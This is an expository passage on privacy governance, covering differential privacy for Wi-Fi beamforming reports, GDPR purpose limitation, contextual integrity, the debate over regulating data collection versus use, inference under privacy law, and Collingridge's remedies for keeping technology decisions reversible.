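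Differential privacy guarantees only that a study would have come out much the same without any one participant, so it also doesn't hide facts about groups. Enough noise to conceal one runner on Strava's map would not have concealed a hundred soldiers running the same loop. It also doesn't prevent inferences drawn from other people's data, such as an insurer's guess about depression from a customer's sleep pattern.

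### Private Wi-Fi feedback

The beamforming reports that laptops send to routers are a natural place to add noise, since nearby strangers can read them. Seif, Kludze and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Controlling Activity Leakage in Wi-Fi CSI Feedback* (December 2025).

A laptop normally rounds each angle in its report to the nearest step on a fixed scale. Under the proposal, it chooses at random between the two steps on either side of the true angle, and picks the nearer one with probability

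e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

With ε at 0.1, this probability is 52.5 percent, so the choice is almost a coin toss. On a scale with 64 steps to the circle, neighbouring steps are 5.6 degrees apart, so the router can still aim its signal roughly the right way. The method needs no new hardware because the format of the report stays the same.

Seif and colleagues used computer simulations to estimate how much the private method weakens the received signal. They measured signal strength as a share of what a perfectly aimed beam would deliver. The median share was 0.97 with ordinary rounding and 0.89 with the private method, and the share never fell below 0.52.

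In 1,000 simulated trials, an eavesdropper tried to tell whether someone was standing still, walking, jogging or running. Random guessing would be wrong 75 percent of the time. With no added noise, the eavesdropper was wrong 19 percent of the time. When the laptop replaced 30 percent of its angles with random nearby steps, the eavesdropper was wrong more than half the time, and the average signal stayed above 0.75.

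Heavier noise can disrupt weak connections. Those that needed 90 percent of the ideal signal lost about 80 percent of their data packets once 70 percent of the angles were random. Connections that needed only half the ideal signal lost fewer than 40 percent even when every angle was random.

These results are more reassuring than the mathematical guarantee. The basic method's guarantee covers only pairs of angles that lie between the same two steps, and ordinary rounding already hides many differences that small. Seif and colleagues offer a second version that covers every pair of angles, but it distorts the signal more.

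The guarantee also applies to one report at a time, and the eavesdropper that Seif and colleagues simulated would collect 10,000 in ten seconds. They estimate that the total privacy loss grows with the square root of the number of reports and call it "well controlled". But with ε at 0.1, the total loss over 10,000 reports is 100 × 0.1, or 10, which means a result could be up to e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely, and that is hardly a guarantee.

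The evidence for the method comes mainly from the simulated attack, which estimated speed with a fixed formula. A neural network trained on noisy reports might do better, and recognising a particular walker, the Karlsruhe team's task, is different from estimating speed. The method is promising, but it needs testing on real routers against an attacker who knows about the noise.

### Purpose limitation

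The GDPR's purpose limitation rule requires an organisation to state its purpose when it collects personal data, and bars new uses that are incompatible with that purpose. To decide whether a new use is compatible, the organisation considers how closely the new purpose is connected to the original one, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, how the new use might affect the people concerned and what safeguards exist.

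The town could probably use its crossing video to decide where to build another crossing, but it would struggle to justify selling the video to a company that checks whether employees on sick leave are out walking. The rule prohibits this sale even if nobody at the town hall had thought of it, because it forbids any incompatible use unless the law makes an exception.

The main weakness is that the purpose can be stated too broadly. If the town writes "public safety" instead of "counting pedestrians", far more uses will seem compatible with it. American agencies stretched the "routine use" exception in the Privacy Act in much the same way. Legislators can also create exceptions later, when an emergency makes the data valuable.

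### Contextual integrity

Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy that relies less on what the organisation wrote down. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, defines privacy as an appropriate flow of information, meaning one that follows the legitimate norms of its setting. Describing a flow requires specifying the sender, the recipient, whom the information is about, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it passes.

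A patient might tell a doctor in confidence how much they drink. If the doctor tells the patient's employer, the subject and the kind of information are the same, but the sender, the recipient and the terms have changed, and most people would object. The theory also explains why someone might dislike being filmed by a street camera even though any passer-by could see them, since they can look back at a passer-by but not at whoever is watching the video.

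It can be unclear which norms apply to information inferred from other data. For example, an insurer might buy a fitness company's data and predict from step counts and weight that a customer has heart disease. Companies that were allowed to have the step counts tend to assume they may use the prediction on the same terms. Nissenbaum disagrees, because people expect medical confidentiality for heart disease however someone learns of it. She compares the data to fertiliser, which is harmless on a field but can be used in a bomb. Legal ingredients don't make the bomb acceptable, and the danger may justify stricter rules for the ingredients too.

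Contextual integrity is hardest to apply to raw sensor signals. A manufacturer of smart lighting and heating controls told researchers that it could not design privacy into its system, because the system recorded only temperature, light and motion. Those readings can show where people are in a building, and combining them with office numbers can show who they are. But people have no norms about a pulse from a motion detector until somebody explains what it reveals. Nissenbaum asks what designers should do when they can't know what others will derive from a signal, and leaves the question open. The theory is therefore a good way to judge a proposed new use, but a limited guide to what a sensor should record.

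### Regulating collection or use

PCAST thought governments should focus more on how people use data than on how they collect and analyze it. It defined a "use" as a specific event that can harm somebody, such as an insurer rejecting an applicant.

PCAST's main argument was that nobody can reliably recognise sensitive data when it is collected, because new algorithms or other data sets may later reveal hidden facts. There are also legitimate reasons for sensors to record more than the minimum. For example, extra detail helps separate signal from noise, and putting a standard phone camera in a burglar alarm is cheaper than designing a special one. PCAST expected that suppressing collection would also suppress the benefits of big data. It also had little faith in asking people's permission, writing that "only in some fantasy world" do they read and understand privacy notices before agreeing.

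To control how data is used, PCAST proposed tagging it with machine-readable rules. The tags would stay on copies of the data, and software would log each use so that auditors could catch violations. Laws would have to penalize those violations. PCAST did accept limits on collection in some clearly private settings, such as health measurement.

Bedoya and Vladeck (2014), privacy lawyers at Georgetown University, used PCAST's main argument against it in comments to the US Commerce Department. They argued that a list of harmful uses to ban cannot be complete if nobody can foresee what people will do with data.

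They added that a society may recognise a harm only long afterwards. In 1987 the US government began compulsory HIV tests for immigrants and barred those who tested positive from permanent residence. Officials presented this as a public health measure, and the ban lasted until 2010. A rule against harmful uses would have done little for those immigrants, because officials did not consider this use of the test results harmful.

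Bedoya and Vladeck also denied that mass collection is inevitable. A company can identify people from photographs only after it decides to build a database of faces. Facebook built one without asking its users, and regulators in Ireland and Hamburg made it delete the face data of everyone in the EU.

The objection that uses are unforeseeable defeats a list of particular uses, but it is weaker against a broad rule. A rule such as "No insurer may set premiums from data about what people do at home" would cover meters, watches and sensors that nobody has invented yet. PCAST's advice to regulate outcomes instead of technologies fits this approach.

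Lawmakers can change even a broad rule about use, as they did when they suspended census confidentiality in wartime, but no change in the law can release a record that nobody made. However, limits on collection don't cover data that organisations already hold, and they are hard to apply to signals a device needs to work, such as a laptop's measurements of its Wi-Fi channel. Bedoya and Vladeck themselves called use limits an "essential backstop" and thought it "perfectly possible" to limit both collection and use.

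### How inference gets round privacy law

Much privacy law relies on notices and on extra protection for certain kinds of data. Solove (2026) argues in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* that inference makes both ineffective.

A privacy notice tells people what a company collects, so that they can decide whether to agree. Solove cites the American retailer Target, which identified pregnant customers from purchases such as unscented lotion and vitamins. The customers knew that Target had a record of what they bought, but they had not made an informed decision to reveal a pregnancy by agreeing to that. A company often can't fix this with a better notice, because it may not yet know what its software will be able to infer.

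Laws that give extra protection to sensitive data, such as health or religion, have a related problem. If a company can infer a pregnancy from shopping, legislators must decide whether a receipt for lotion is health data. If it isn't, companies can avoid the law by inferring health facts from receipts. If it is, almost any record might qualify, and the law would no longer single out sensitive data for extra protection.

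In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a Lithuanian case that publishing the name of someone's partner can count as processing sensitive data, because it may indirectly reveal that person's sexual orientation. Taken literally, the ruling could make many ordinary records sensitive.

In the United States, the rules on inferred personal data depend partly on the state. California's consumer privacy law treats inferences a company draws to build a profile of someone as personal information, and in 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people may ask to see them. A 2023 law in Washington state covers health information that companies infer from data unrelated to health. These rules help once a company has made an inference, but the company can't use them to determine in advance which of its other records are sensitive.

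Solove's statement that sorting sensitive data from the rest becomes "nearly impossible" may go too far. As Engelmann and Nissenbaum argued, some data reveal very little about some traits, and a hospital diagnosis is still much better evidence of an illness than a shopping basket. But Solove is right that a fixed list of sensitive data will go out of date. With a rule against acting on an inferred pregnancy, legislators wouldn't have to decide whether lotion purchases are sensitive, although they would again have to decide which actions are harmful.

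### Staying able to reverse course

Genus and Stirling think that writers who cite Collingridge's dilemma of control often neglect the remedies he proposed. San Diego had no such remedy when it closed a "smart lamp post" project after people objected that police were using its video in criminal investigations. The cameras stayed on, Mascareñas writes, because the city could not turn them off without cutting power to the rest of the lamp post.

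The table applies four of Collingridge's remedies to the invented town.

| Remedy | Meaning | What the town could do |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigible decisions | People can discover that a decision was wrong and reverse it | Have an outsider audit every search of the video each year |
| Open options | Alternatives remain available | Avoid equipment that works with only one supplier's system, and keep some crossings on simple counters |
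| Low entrenchment | Few other things come to depend on the technology | Give each camera its own switch and a removable bracket, and don't let other departments build services on the video |
| Tolerance of error | A mistake comes to light quickly and costs little | Start with five crossings and delete video after a day |

The town could also set an expiry date for the cameras. UNC Charlotte's *Governance Policy and Process* limited a street-safety research programme to four years from October 2018, with a possible extension. With an expiry date, supporters have to win a vote to keep the cameras, rather than opponents having to win one to remove them. This addresses the stage of function creep at which an exception continues because nobody has to justify it any more.

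But renewals can become automatic, as approvals did on the boards that reviewed computer matching. The auditor should not be the company that sold the cameras, since Collingridge warned that experts close to a technology tend to be too optimistic about it. Somebody must also be able to say no, because he thought that learning from mistakes requires groups with different interests to share power, each with a veto. Genus and Stirling object that he never explained how to identify the affected groups in advance or make sure they have any influence. In the town, those groups might include street traders, protesters and visitors who have no vote there.

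Flexibility usually costs money. One large system with built-in cameras would probably be cheaper per crossing than small, separate, removable units. Collingridge accepted the extra cost because big, expensive systems that need special infrastructure are slow and costly to correct. When nobody knows what correcting a mistake would cost, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because people lose less if they abandon them.

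None of these remedies can retrieve data already disclosed. The town could remove every camera in an afternoon but could not retrieve video that a police force or a thief had copied. An audit a year after the leak would only establish what had happened. Reversible decisions therefore work much better when the town also records little and deletes it quickly, because less data can then leak before anyone notices a mistake.

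### Discoveries that limits would prevent

The main objection to all these limits is that they also block good uses that nobody foresaw, such as counting birds with old weather radar scans. In *How to Regulate Harmful Inferences*, Ohm (2021) credits the legal scholar Alicia Solow-Niederman with acknowledging that inference can be harmful but also can be science. It is difficult to prevent the harmful inferences without also preventing the science, because both may use the same data and methods.

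Nobody knows how many discoveries would be lost by limiting collection, because nobody can count what people would have found in data they never collected. That uncertainty doesn't favour either side. Nissenbaum (2017), in *Deregulating Collection*, argues that advocates of free collection exaggerate what the public would lose and that their position suits the dominant data companies. She also points out that giving up limits on collection does not guarantee the promised benefits. This is fair, but it does not show that the losses would be small.

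Some limits restrict the use of data much less than others. Data about rain or birds needs few restrictions, if any. Differential privacy still allows researchers to study large groups, though it makes small groups and rare conditions harder to study. The GDPR treats scientific research and statistics as compatible with the original purpose of collection, given suitable safeguards, so purpose limitation need not stop a hospital from studying its old X-rays. Recording less and deleting early are more restrictive because they prevent good uses as well as bad ones.

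Deletion can't be undone either, so it conflicts with Collingridge's advice to keep options open. The town has to weigh the harm of losing its crossing video against the harm of a leak. If a researcher later wants to know why people trip on the kerb, they can run a new study with volunteers, but nobody can repair a leak, so deletion is the better choice. If a hospital destroyed a rare-disease registry, however, researchers could not recreate its thirty years of records, and patients might lose a treatment. It makes more sense for the hospital to keep the data, restrict access tightly and accept some risk.
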